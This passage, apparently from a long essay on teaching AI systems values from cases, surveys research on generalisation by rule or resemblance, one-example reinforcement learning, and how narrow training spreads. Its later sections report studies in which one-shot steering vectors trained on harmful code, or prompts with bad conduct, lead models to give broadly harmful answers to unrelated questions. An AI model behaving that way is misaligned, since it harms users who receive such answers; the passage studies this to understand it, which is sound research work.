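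Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson used cases to find principles. In their program GenEth (2014), an ethicist describes dilemmas, scores how far each possible action satisfies or violates certain duties, and says which action is better. The program then uses *inductive logic programming* to search for a rule that covers the better choices and excludes the worse ones. The Andersons put multiple-choice questions about such dilemmas to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's about 88 per cent of the time. An earlier program of theirs needed only four training cases to learn when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, because people had already reduced each case to scores on three duties. The Andersons later used a principle learned in this way to guide a robot for the care of elderly people.

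Marcello Guarini (2006) tested whether a learner could judge moral cases without stated principles. He trained small neural networks on short descriptions of killing and letting die, labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the networks classified many new descriptions correctly. Guarini did not conclude that particularism was right, because people also reconsider their verdicts, and he argued that it is hard to see how they could do so systematically without something like principles.

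In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, which used the same approach on a far larger scale. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, and people agreed with more than 90 per cent of its verdicts on situations held out from training. But members of the public soon found that small additions could reverse a verdict. Delphi classified genocide as wrong, for example, but as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". The model evidently had not learned from its training cases which additions should make no difference. In 2025 the team published further results in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, which cites Rawls and explores hybrids of learned judgements and explicit principles.

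### Precedents for AI systems

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to collect cases that would show which facts matter. They began with 33 requests for legal advice, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of answer an AI system should give, from a refusal to specific advice, and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these facts included whether children played and what data the advertisers collected. GPT-4 then wrote variations that each altered one such fact. The researchers planned for members of the public to rate possible answers to each version and correct badly written cases.

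A repository of this kind still relies on general knowledge, because experts choose which facts to vary. The variations resemble the single-respect comparisons that made ARIEL's analogies reliable. If people accept specific advice for one version of a case and reject it for another, the altered fact must have made the difference, provided that GPT-4 changed nothing else important.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested precedents against written rules. In one task, participants decided whether moderators of three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment. In another, they rated how toxic a post was, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had only seen such abuse online and those of people who had also been targets of it. Some participants worked from the existing guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one,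 as measured by a language model, and marked which applied. The procedure then derived the decision from the marked cases, so the precedents were binding. Language models did the same tasks.

| Whose decisions the participants had to match | People: gain from precedents over rules | Language models: gain from precedents over rules |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen abuse but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
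| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 points (could be chance) | 10.6 points (could be chance) |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy. They do not show that cases are better than principles in general, because the precedents came from the same communities and groups whose decisions the participants had to match. The guidelines may have left out much of what those people cared about. A fairer comparison would have used rules derived from the same past decisions.

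The human participants also made their own decisions after looking at the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. People could apparently recognise a relevant precedent without giving it enough weight. In AmItheAsshole, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules, while binding precedents made no clear difference. Chen and Zhang suggest this may be because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

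They also varied the number of precedents, with simulated human decisions. Accuracy levelled off at about three or five precedents in some groups but was still rising at ten in the Games community. Results with one or three precedents were erratic. Sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right verdict, so a single precedent can decide a case well only if the search finds the right one.

He and colleagues instead tried to improve the principles by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use, as courts do with statutes. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots, both changes made a panel of models agree more often about whether an answer complied with a rule. The models could still agree on a reading the drafters did not want. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has nothing like *stare decisis* to narrow the range of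 readings over time.

Caputo argues for using cases and principles together, since a principle needs applications to give it content and an analogy needs theory to guide it. When he wrote, nobody had trained a language model on the Washington team's case repository. Jin and colleagues have since trained a model on short rules with illustrative cases, but not on cases from that repository. Other researchers have compared bare rules with explained values in model specifications. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, still describe case repositories as an avenue for research and say that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgements that full legal analogy requires.

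A repository also needs a way to deal with bad precedents. Chen and Zhang's procedure treats every past decision as correct, so one mistaken removal of a comment can lead to others like it. Courts limit this damage by hearing appeals, and some can overrule earlier decisions. The household assistant's user would similarly need to be able to withdraw a verdict, and the assistant would need to record which later decisions relied on it.

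## Do neural networks generalise by resemblance or by rule?

Guarini gave his networks no principles, but they may still have learned one from their training cases. A network that classifies a new case correctly might be using *rule-based generalisation*, judging the case by the few features specified in a rule and ignoring its other similarities to the training cases. Or it might be using *exemplar-based generalisation*, comparing the new case with all the training cases. The two methods agree on most cases, so researchers test networks on cases where the methods differ.

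### The withheld combination

Dasgupta and colleagues adapted such a test from psychology. The coloured "dax" and "fep" shapes in the opening section come from its main condition, *partial exposure*. Each item has two features, but only one determines the label. The learner sees three of the four possible combinations and must label the fourth.

The household assistant could face the same test. Suppose it can disclose something to a guest by reading it aloud or by showing it on the kitchen screen, and the user has judged three combinations:

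| | Read aloud | Shown on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence | wrong | withheld |
| A shopping list | acceptable | acceptable |

As with the coloured shapes, a learner that judges by overall similarity cannot decide about the withheld case, because the case shares its content with the disclosure that the user called wrong and its manner with one she called acceptable. A learner that looks for a simple rule will classify showing the confidence as wrong. Reading aloud was wrong once and acceptable once, so of the two features only the content explains all three verdicts.

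The three verdicts also fit a rule on which a disclosure is wrong only if it is both confidential and read aloud, so they do not prove the second learner right. The test shows which generalisation a learner adopts when several fit the verdicts, and a learner counts as rule-based here if it uses as few features as possible.

A learner might also fail the test because it pays more attention to the irrelevant feature. Dasgupta and colleagues use two further conditions to separate this *feature-level bias* from a preference for exemplars. All three conditions test the learner on the same withheld case.

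| Condition | Verdicts that the learner sees | Similarity learner | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | confidence aloud (wrong), list on screen (acceptable) | undecided | undecided |
| Zero shot | confidence aloud (wrong), list aloud (acceptable) | wrong | wrong |
| Partial exposure | all three | undecided | wrong |

In the cue-conflict condition, either feature explains the verdicts, so any departure from an even split shows which feature the learner favours. The researchers then calculate

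feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5,

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure.

A rule-based learner scores zero on the second measure. An exemplar-based learner gets worse when it sees the list on the screen, although that verdict matches what it had already learned.

### What standard networks did

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on programs whose behaviour they knew. A linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, had no exemplar bias, and a program designed to generalise by similarity had a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones were more exemplar-based.

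They then trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. After training only on reviews without the word, the network correctly classified 84 per cent of the withheld reviews, which contained it. When the training set also included reviews that contained "film" but had the opposite sentiment to the withheld ones, accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Feature-level bias contributed to this result. The network got only 20 per cent right in the cue-conflict condition, so the word was evidently easier for it to learn than the sentiment.

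The researchers could make a cleaner comparison with photographs of celebrities, because they could try six pairs of attributes. Exemplar bias varied with how easy the attributes were to learn, but it remained above zero after the researchers adjusted for this. In one test, a network learned to tell men from women and then classified blond men, whom it had not seen in training. It was right 60 per cent of the time when its training data included correctly labelled photographs of blond women, and 75 per cent when the researchers removed those photographs.

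The drop came from the absence of one combination of hair colour and sex, rather than from the correlation between the two that the blond women had introduced. It disappeared when the researchers used a training set with an equally strong correlation that included some examples of every combination. The household assistant may likewise learn more from a verdict on a confidence shown on the screen than from further verdicts on the other three combinations.

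### Learning from weights and learning from the prompt

These networks learned by adjusting their *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly their parts affect one another. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. A developer could therefore pass on the user's correction by including it in the prompt of later conversations or by fine-tuning the model on it.

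In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the partial-exposure test to small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. When the models had learned the three combinations through training, they labelled the fourth by rule. When the three combinations appeared only in the prompt, the models gave each of the two labels supported by similarity equally often. The test included a third label so that the researchers could distinguish this even split from random guessing.

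Language models already trained on large amounts of text behaved differently. Chan and colleagues tested models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights, using colour and shape words in the prompt. Because the largest model favoured colour, they used the cue-conflict condition as a baseline and measured how much more often each model followed the predictive feature. The largest model was partly rule-based, the middle one less so, and the smallest almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to generalise by rule because language contains many rule-like patterns. In support of this, small transformers also generalised by rule from the prompt once their training included sequences that required it.

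These results are four years old and do not show that training always produces rules. Dasgupta's networks also learned through their weights, but they relied on exemplars. Chan and colleagues did not test how the pretrained language models generalise from their weights, because that would have required controlling the training data.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a different task, reported in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. Small transformers learned the order of seven images from neighbouring pairs only (A ranks above B, B above C, and so on). Those that had stored the order in their weights could also rank images further apart. Those that saw the pairs in the prompt mostly found the matching pair and copied its answer, so they failed on distant pairs unless one image came from an end of the order. They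 could do better if their training included distant pairs or suitable mathematical problems.

Experiments with a large model suggest the opposite. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, some of whose names always came before their descriptions. When asked to identify one of these celebrities from the description, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, whereas the model with the dataset in its prompt was almost always right. Putting the data in the prompt also gave better results on simple logical inferences, though by smaller margins, and it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact stated about them in the data.

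Prior training may account for much of the disagreement. Gemini has had a great deal of training in reasoning about text in a prompt, while small transformers trained on artificial sequences have had none. The tasks also differ, since the celebrity test requires the model to use a stated fact in reverse, not to decide which feature explains a label.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model first write out inferences from the data in its prompt, then adding them to the training set. In many tests this did better than fine-tuning or in-context learning alone. A developer could do the same with a user's correction, but it would be riskier because the inferences about celebrities followed from the data, whereas inferences from "this was wrong" depend on which principle the model adopts. If it adopts the broadest one, the developer will train the model to apply the correction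 too widely.

### How a prompt steers the generalisation

The way a case is presented in the prompt can change what a model learns from it. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude models several tests of whether they generalise by shape or by colour, including the cue-conflict condition. All three relied more on shape when they learned categories from photographs than from descriptions. Models also tended to generalise by shape more after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same features in reverse order. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the feature a speaker mentions first as more important.

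These tests measure only which feature a model prefers, but they suggest that a user who complains "you read a private message to a guest" may get a different result from one who says "a guest heard you read a private message", although both describe the same incident.

The choice of examples also matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with an equal number that identified the task. Two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion weights, did better with the identifying demonstrations on both tasks tested, and the difference generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. This suggests that recent models can benefit from cases that narrow down the possibilities, but it does not show that they represent what they learn as a rule.

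Prompts may also have less predictable effects than training. In a study of artificial grammars, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different models became about equally proficient through fine-tuning but varied widely when they learned from examples in the prompt. A correction that works in an assistant's prompt may therefore work less well after the developer switches models.

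### Forming new words

Coloured shapes are simple enough for researchers to control every feature, but language provides a more natural test because it contains both regular and irregular patterns. English speakers consistently add -ity to adjectives ending in -able ("available" becomes "availability") and -ness to those ending in -ish ("selfish" becomes "selfishness"). Adjectives ending in -ive or -ous are less predictable.

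In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study GPT-J, an early language model whose training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives of each type, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded whether GPT-J preferred -ity or -ness. They then fitted two simpler programs to words from the same training text, one that learned rules and one that compared each new adjective with stored words. The table shows how often the best version of each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

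| Ending | Pattern in English | Rule program | Exemplar program |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | regular | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | regular | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | variable | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | variable | 65.7% | 70.3% |

Both programs make the same predictions for the regular endings, so those cases cannot show whether GPT-J generalises by resemblance or by rule. On the variable endings, the exemplar program matched GPT-J more closely, though its advantage over the best rule program for -ive was small enough to be chance. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule program chose -ity, as most of the similar words do. But "manipulativeness" is far more common in the training text than "manipulativity", and both GPT-J and the best exemplar program chose -ness.

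Hofmann and colleagues found that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's behaviour even where the pattern was regular. Analogy explains this better than a rule does, which counts against the possibility that GPT-J uses rules for regular words and analogy for the rest. They conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy. The evidence is strong that stored words influence its choices, but even the best exemplar program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30 per cent of the variable words.

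They also found that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while GPT-J gives extra weight to words that occur often. If a model learned verdicts this way, one incident repeated many times would count as many cases. The children in Xu and Tenenbaum's last experiment did not make this mistake when they heard one object named three times.

A model's behaviour, including the order in which it learns things, may look rule-like even if the model hasn't learned a rule. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, distinguished classes of verbs before it had learned how individual verbs behave, which suggests that it learned the abstraction first. But *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) shows in a simulation that a learner with only stored examples can produce the same order.

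### Using a newly met verb

An English speaker who reads "it blorked that" can infer that "that was blorked by it" is also correct, without knowing what "blork" means. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. People and models first learned which nouns could be the subject and which the object of "blorked" in active sentences. They then had to put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences, where the order is normally reversed.

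The researchers varied how much the new verb resembled familiar ones. In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, much as they might shelter them. In the third, people blorked drinks, which suggests "sip" or "gulp".

In the first two experiments, people did as well on passive sentences as on active ones, but every language model did worse on the passives. In the third, which Wilson and Frank did not test on people, some models succeeded, including BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, while others still had difficulty. Wilson and Frank conclude that the successful models relied on an analogy with verbs they had already learned, whereas people could use the grammatical pattern alone.

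The comparison has limits. The researchers excluded 38 of 118 participants, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough, so the result describes people who had mastered those sentences. The largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, and all the models learned the verb through fine-tuning. Chan's and Lampinen's results suggest that a much larger model might behave differently if it was given "blorked" in its prompt.

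Training on a wide range of tasks may also help. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) argues that ordinary training on text teaches models to retrieve examples of a word but not to form the overhypotheses that help children learn the next word. It contrasts this with earlier work by Lake and Baroni, whose transformer learned to combine familiar parts in new ways after training on many artificial grammars. An assistant might similarly need to see many users' values, each with its own scope, before it can judge the scope of a new one.

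### From shapes and verbs to verdicts

If these findings carry over to values, how a judgement spreads may depend on whether the assistant receives it in a prompt or through fine-tuning. A large model with the user's complaint in its prompt may work out the implications for the kitchen screen, whereas fine-tuning on the incident may teach it only to avoid reading messages aloud. But lessons from a prompt can also spread too widely. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that prompts containing examples of bad conduct in one narrow area led models from four families to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and telling the models to put safety first reduced the effect. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links how far trained behaviour spreads to the context used in training.

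*MoVa* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting as ways to get language models to identify the moral concerns that a text expresses, such as loyalty or sanctity. On new kinds of text, fine-tuning a model on 50 or 300 examples often gave worse results than prompting alone. With 30,000 examples, fine-tuning usually helped, but prompting still gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons. This supports caution about fine-tuning on a few verdicts, although recognising that a text appeals to loyalty is a different task from deciding whether an act was disloyal.

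The artificial tasks leave out much of what makes moral judgement difficult. Their designers choose two features and make sure the learner can detect both, whereas the household assistant has to learn that the sender's expectations matter and may have no record of them. A label such as "dax" also means nothing before the experiment begins, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about privacy before anyone labels a disclosure as wrong. That training could help it find the right principle, or lead it to apply other people's norms to a user who does not share them.

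The tasks also have a known correct answer. Dasgupta and colleagues had already decided that colour determined the label when they withheld the green circle, so a model that ignored shape was correct. In ethics, ignoring a feature is not always right. In the earlier example of the cancelled train, a guest's presence counted in favour of reading a message aloud, although it usually counts against it. An assistant could therefore score as perfectly rule-based on the household version of the test and still be wrong about what the user wants. She may mind guests hearing her confidences but not mind them glancing at a screen they can barely read, and her three verdicts would be the same whether or not she made that distinction.

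## What can a language model learn from one training example?

Researchers have trained language models on a single mathematics problem, a single piece of harmful code or a single odd statement. Each time, this changed the models' answers to questions very different from the example. The household assistant's developer may have only the user's first complaint to train on, so it matters how one example causes such changes and whether the model learns the right lesson from it.

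### Training on one mathematics problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with a stored one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used a version in which an attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

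advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect. The model writes the solutions, so the example supplies only a question and an answer.

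Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with 128 copies of one problem, which the model attempted 1,024 times per step. One such problem asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the dataset lists 12.8 as the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered 12.7 in 58 per cent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 per cent.

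Training on the sail problem alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 72.8 per cent. Training on a different problem alone raised it to 73.6 per cent, the same as training on the full collection of 1,209 problems that both came from. The researchers tried fourteen problems one at a time, and twelve of them raised accuracy by between 28 and 38 percentage points. The model almost never produced the stored answers to the other two, because one answer was wrong and the other problem was too hard. Training on a geometry problem improved accuracy on algebra problems as well as geometry problems.

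The benefit varied between models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After the sail problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (not specialised) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
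| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

These figures are somewhat too high for every trained version, because the researchers reported the stage of training that scored best on the benchmarks. They also chose the sail problem by first training on the whole collection and ranking the problems by how much the model's success on them had varied. A developer with one complaint has no collection to choose from, though the results for the other problems suggest that the choice of problem is not critical.

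### How much the problem contributed

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out where the improvement came from. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers did not always choose the stage of training in the same way, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| What the model received | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for answering 12.8, as in the dataset | 74.8% |
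| Reward for answering 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4% |
| Reward for answering 4, a wrong answer that it sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| Reward for a huge number that it never gave | 64.4% |
| Reward for any answer that the marking program could read | 65.4% |
| No reward, only pressure towards more varied output | 63.4% |
| No training, but the sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% |

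Much of the gain came from presentation. The marking program looks for the final answer in a box, and the untrained model supplied a box in only 60 per cent of its MATH500 answers. It also tended to repeat itself at the end of an answer without finishing. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, produced about two-thirds of the improvement on the six benchmarks. Training the model to vary its output, with no reward, also produced some of the gain for about twenty steps, before the answers became nonsense. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that using one example to train a model to give less varied output also worked, with average scores of 33.1 and 42.9 in two comparisons, against 32.1 and 41.2 for training on thousands of examples. If opposite pressures both help, part of the improvement probably has little to do with what the example contains.

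The content of the sail problem still made some difference. The researchers cut it down to its last step, "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the only step the model often got wrong. Training on this version gave an average of 30.0 per cent, little better than the 29.2 per cent from rewarding readable answers and well below the 35.0 per cent from the full problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that a problem with several steps gives the model more ways of reasoning to explore.

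Putting the sail problem in the prompt gave most of the improvement that training did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0 per cent on MATH500 without the problem, 75.4 per cent with the problem and a model-written solution in its prompt, and 79.2 per cent after training. The four examples that the model's developers normally use raised the score only to 59.2 per cent.

Rewarding the wrong answer 4 did more damage than rewarding a number the model never produced, because a reward can reinforce only answers that occur. Similarly, an assistant might learn more from a mistaken complaint that matches something it already tends to do than from an absurd one. Many wrong labels could also outweigh the benefit of a large collection. With random errors in 90 per cent of the 1,209 answers, the average score was 31.2 per cent, below the result for training on the sail problem alone.

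The model eventually memorised its example. It solved the sail problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its average benchmark score rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. The pressure towards variety caused occasional mistakes on the sail problem, so the advantages used to update the model never quite disappeared. After about 1.4 million attempts, its solutions to the sail problem began to mix the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, though its solutions to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

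### Did the example teach anything?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already "buried in the base model". A single problem contains almost no mathematical knowledge, and the model could nearly solve this one before training. On this view, training elicits an ability the model rarely used rather than teaching it a new one.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles and supports the same view. Training on one puzzle improved performance only on puzzles of the same type. The model learned even from a puzzle it had solved only occasionally, but learned nothing from one it never solved. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports wider transfer. Training on a single mathematics problem improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem designed to combine several subjects worked better still. The two results are compatible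 if an example brings out the skills its solution uses, since solving equations is useful in physics but may not help with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

Researchers often try to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts (the chance of failing every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6 per cent). If it can do this before training, training has only made the solution more frequent. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through ordinary reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy at the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but before training it could already solve 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. Simple read-outs of the model's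 internal activity also detected errors in reasoning about equally well throughout training. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model had the knowledge before training.

Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose, to 96.9 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that other researchers treat such rises as evidence of new ability, and argues that training can combine steps a model already performs into longer solutions that it could not previously find. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and became active later, and a larger, stable group that training only strengthened. These three studies concern reinforcement learning in general, usually with many problems. They suggest that long training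 on varied problems may teach a model something new, but they do little to weaken the case that training on a single problem mostly elicits abilities the model already has.

One complaint may be enough to make a model keep confidences more reliably if it already knows how to keep them. The user would still have to teach it an arbitrary dislike, such as her objection to hearing her middle name. Answers are also easier to check in mathematics than in questions of value. The sail problem has one correct answer, so a program can score a million attempts against it. The user has judged only one act, and she might have to judge each of the assistant's alternatives herself.

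### Steering a model with one example

Reinforcement learning adjusts all of a model's weights. A much smaller intervention leaves them alone and alters the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model while it is processing it. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector.

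Each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so adding the vector moves every point in the same direction. Some directions correspond roughly to ideas, and moving along one of them makes its idea more prominent in what the model writes.

In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained steering vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on one example each. Each vector contained 5,120 numbers. Dunefsky gave the model the beginning of a harmless program and adjusted the vector until a particular harmful continuation became more likely. He repeated this with four continuations. He then asked the steered model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming and sampled 150 to 200 answers to each. A second model scored the answers, and he discarded the incoherent ones.

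All four vectors made harmful answers to the unrelated questions much more likely. For example, when Dunefsky asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, 3 to 19 of 100 answers contained the word "suppress", depending on the vector, and none did without steering. An auxiliary vector that he added in every steered run had much less effect by itself. Steering did not make every answer harmful, and it made some less coherent.

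One example was enough to find a direction with broad effects, but different examples led to different directions. Dunefsky compared the four vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The six pairs had similarities between 0.22 and 0.37, with a median of 0.27, or an angle of about 74 degrees. The vectors should have been nearly identical if the model had a single internal direction for bad conduct. They were still more similar than two random directions in so many dimensions, which would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. A vector trained on a harmful reply in ordinary language resembled them less, with a median similarity of 0.10.

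The breadth of the effect also depended on the strength of the steering. Dunefsky tested this with one vector and one question, counting words associated with harmful attitudes in general and words associated with computer security. As he increased the strength, general harmful words first became more common, then gave way to code and talk of hacking from the original example. His explanation, which he calls extremely speculative, is that a weak vector has to fit the question, where only its general content makes sense, while a strong vector displaces the question. By analogy, a vector trained on the user's complaint might make the household assistant more discreet about diagnoses, and a stronger version might make it bring up private messages in every conversation.

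Dunefsky also noticed, but did not measure, that code that was less obviously malicious did not seem to have these broad effects. He suspects that the model did not recognise such code as malicious. If he is right, an example can bring out a general idea only if the model already recognises the example as an instance of it. For instance, an assistant that did not recognise reading a message aloud as a betrayal would not become more discreet in general after training on the incident.

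### When one statement leaks

Training on a single text can also lead a model to apply what it learned in contexts where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords, such as a colour, a food or a place. Some texts were true and others were absurd. One described hurricanes as popular gathering places and linked joy to the colour vermilion. They inserted each text separately into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of a model's ordinary training. After learning about joy and vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin.

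They measured this leakage, which they call *priming*, as

priming score = average of [P(keyword given prompt, after training) ÷ P(keyword given prompt, before training)],

taken over prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" after such a prompt rose from 0.0001 to 0.02, that prompt would contribute a ratio of 200. The keyword often displaced an answer that the model had previously given with confidence. Leakage was much weaker, though still present, when a prompt concerned another theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

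The best of eight predictors of leakage was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the text before training. Texts usually leaked if that probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly leaked otherwise. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it made the link between keyword probability and leakage much weaker.

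Surprising texts might leak more because a model has to change more to learn them. Sun and colleagues tested this by checking whether leakage and memorisation rose together during the first few training steps. They did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the cause remains unknown.

They had more success in reducing the leakage, and tried two methods:

- *Stepping stones* lead up to a surprising word through less surprising ones. Instead of stating that a ripe banana is vermilion, the rewritten text first calls it bright red-orange. On the 48 texts that had leaked most, this cut the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in the other two models. In PaLM 2 it worked better than rephrasing the text or spelling out its consequences.
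- *Ignoring the largest updates* means cancelling the 8 per cent of weight changes that are greatest and keeping the rest. This cut the score by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, and it also worked in the other models. The models still remembered the texts, and PaLM 2 predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Stepping stones also provide evidence that surprise causes leakage, because they changed how surprising the keyword was but kept the statement much the same. The study used small models and measured the spread of single words, so it doesn't show that moral verdicts spread in the same way. If they do, the complaints most important to train on are also the most likely to leak, because users have to correct an assistant where its expectations are wrong.

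### Why was one example enough for a vector?

Dunefsky's result puzzled one of the researchers who had earlier found that fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of insecure code could make it behave badly in general. The researcher commented on Dunefsky's post that the fine-tuning effect had depended on diverse training data, whereas the steering vector needed only one example, and suggested that memorisation could explain the difference.

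Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so a model can learn to produce one harmful program after one particular prompt while its other behaviour stays almost the same. As the examples become more varied, memorising each one takes more changes, and a general tendency that fits them all becomes easier to learn. A steering vector has only 5,120 adjustable numbers and applies to every prompt, so a vector that makes the harmful program more likely will usually affect other answers too.

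Earlier work on how networks learn makes the first half of this explanation plausible. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) asked why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise from real data. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and similar examples push in similar directions. Suppose each example pushes by 1 in a direction shared by all the examples and by 3 in a direction of its own. With one example, the push in its own direction is larger. With 25, the shared pushes add up to 25 while each individual push is still 3, so training favours the change that helps all the examples.

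Dunefsky largely agreed with the proposed explanation but pointed to another possible cause. He had trained the vectors towards a fixed, modest target rather than to make the harmful continuation as likely as possible, and the steered model still produced the exact continuation less than once in a million attempts. A vector trained to reproduce its example reliably might have had narrower effects. He planned experiments to separate the two causes, but the exchange includes only an informal check, in which an average of the harmful-code vectors still seemed to produce harmful answers.

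The other one-example experiments suggest that the number of adjustable weights is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues let training change a model's weights freely, yet training on one problem improved its answers across mathematics, even after the model had begun to produce gibberish on that problem. Reinforcement learning may differ from fine-tuning because the model learns from its own varied attempts and not from one fixed text. But Sun and colleagues trained on fixed texts, and their models both memorised a statement and applied its keyword elsewhere, so memorising an example doesn't by itself prevent its effects from spreading. Cancelling the largest weight changes removed most of this spread and left the memory intact. A direct test of the explanation would train on the same harmful continuation several times, with more adjustable weights each time but the same target probability.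 If the explanation is right, the effect on unrelated answers should shrink as the number of adjustable weights grows.

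## How far does a value learned from narrow data spread?

Dunefsky's steering vectors, each trained on a single example, changed a model's answers to unrelated questions. In other experiments, agents trained on a hundred thousand cases still learned the wrong goal because all the cases shared the same incidental feature. How far a learned value spreads therefore depends on the number of cases, how they differ, and what the model already treats as similar.

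### A coin that was always in the same place

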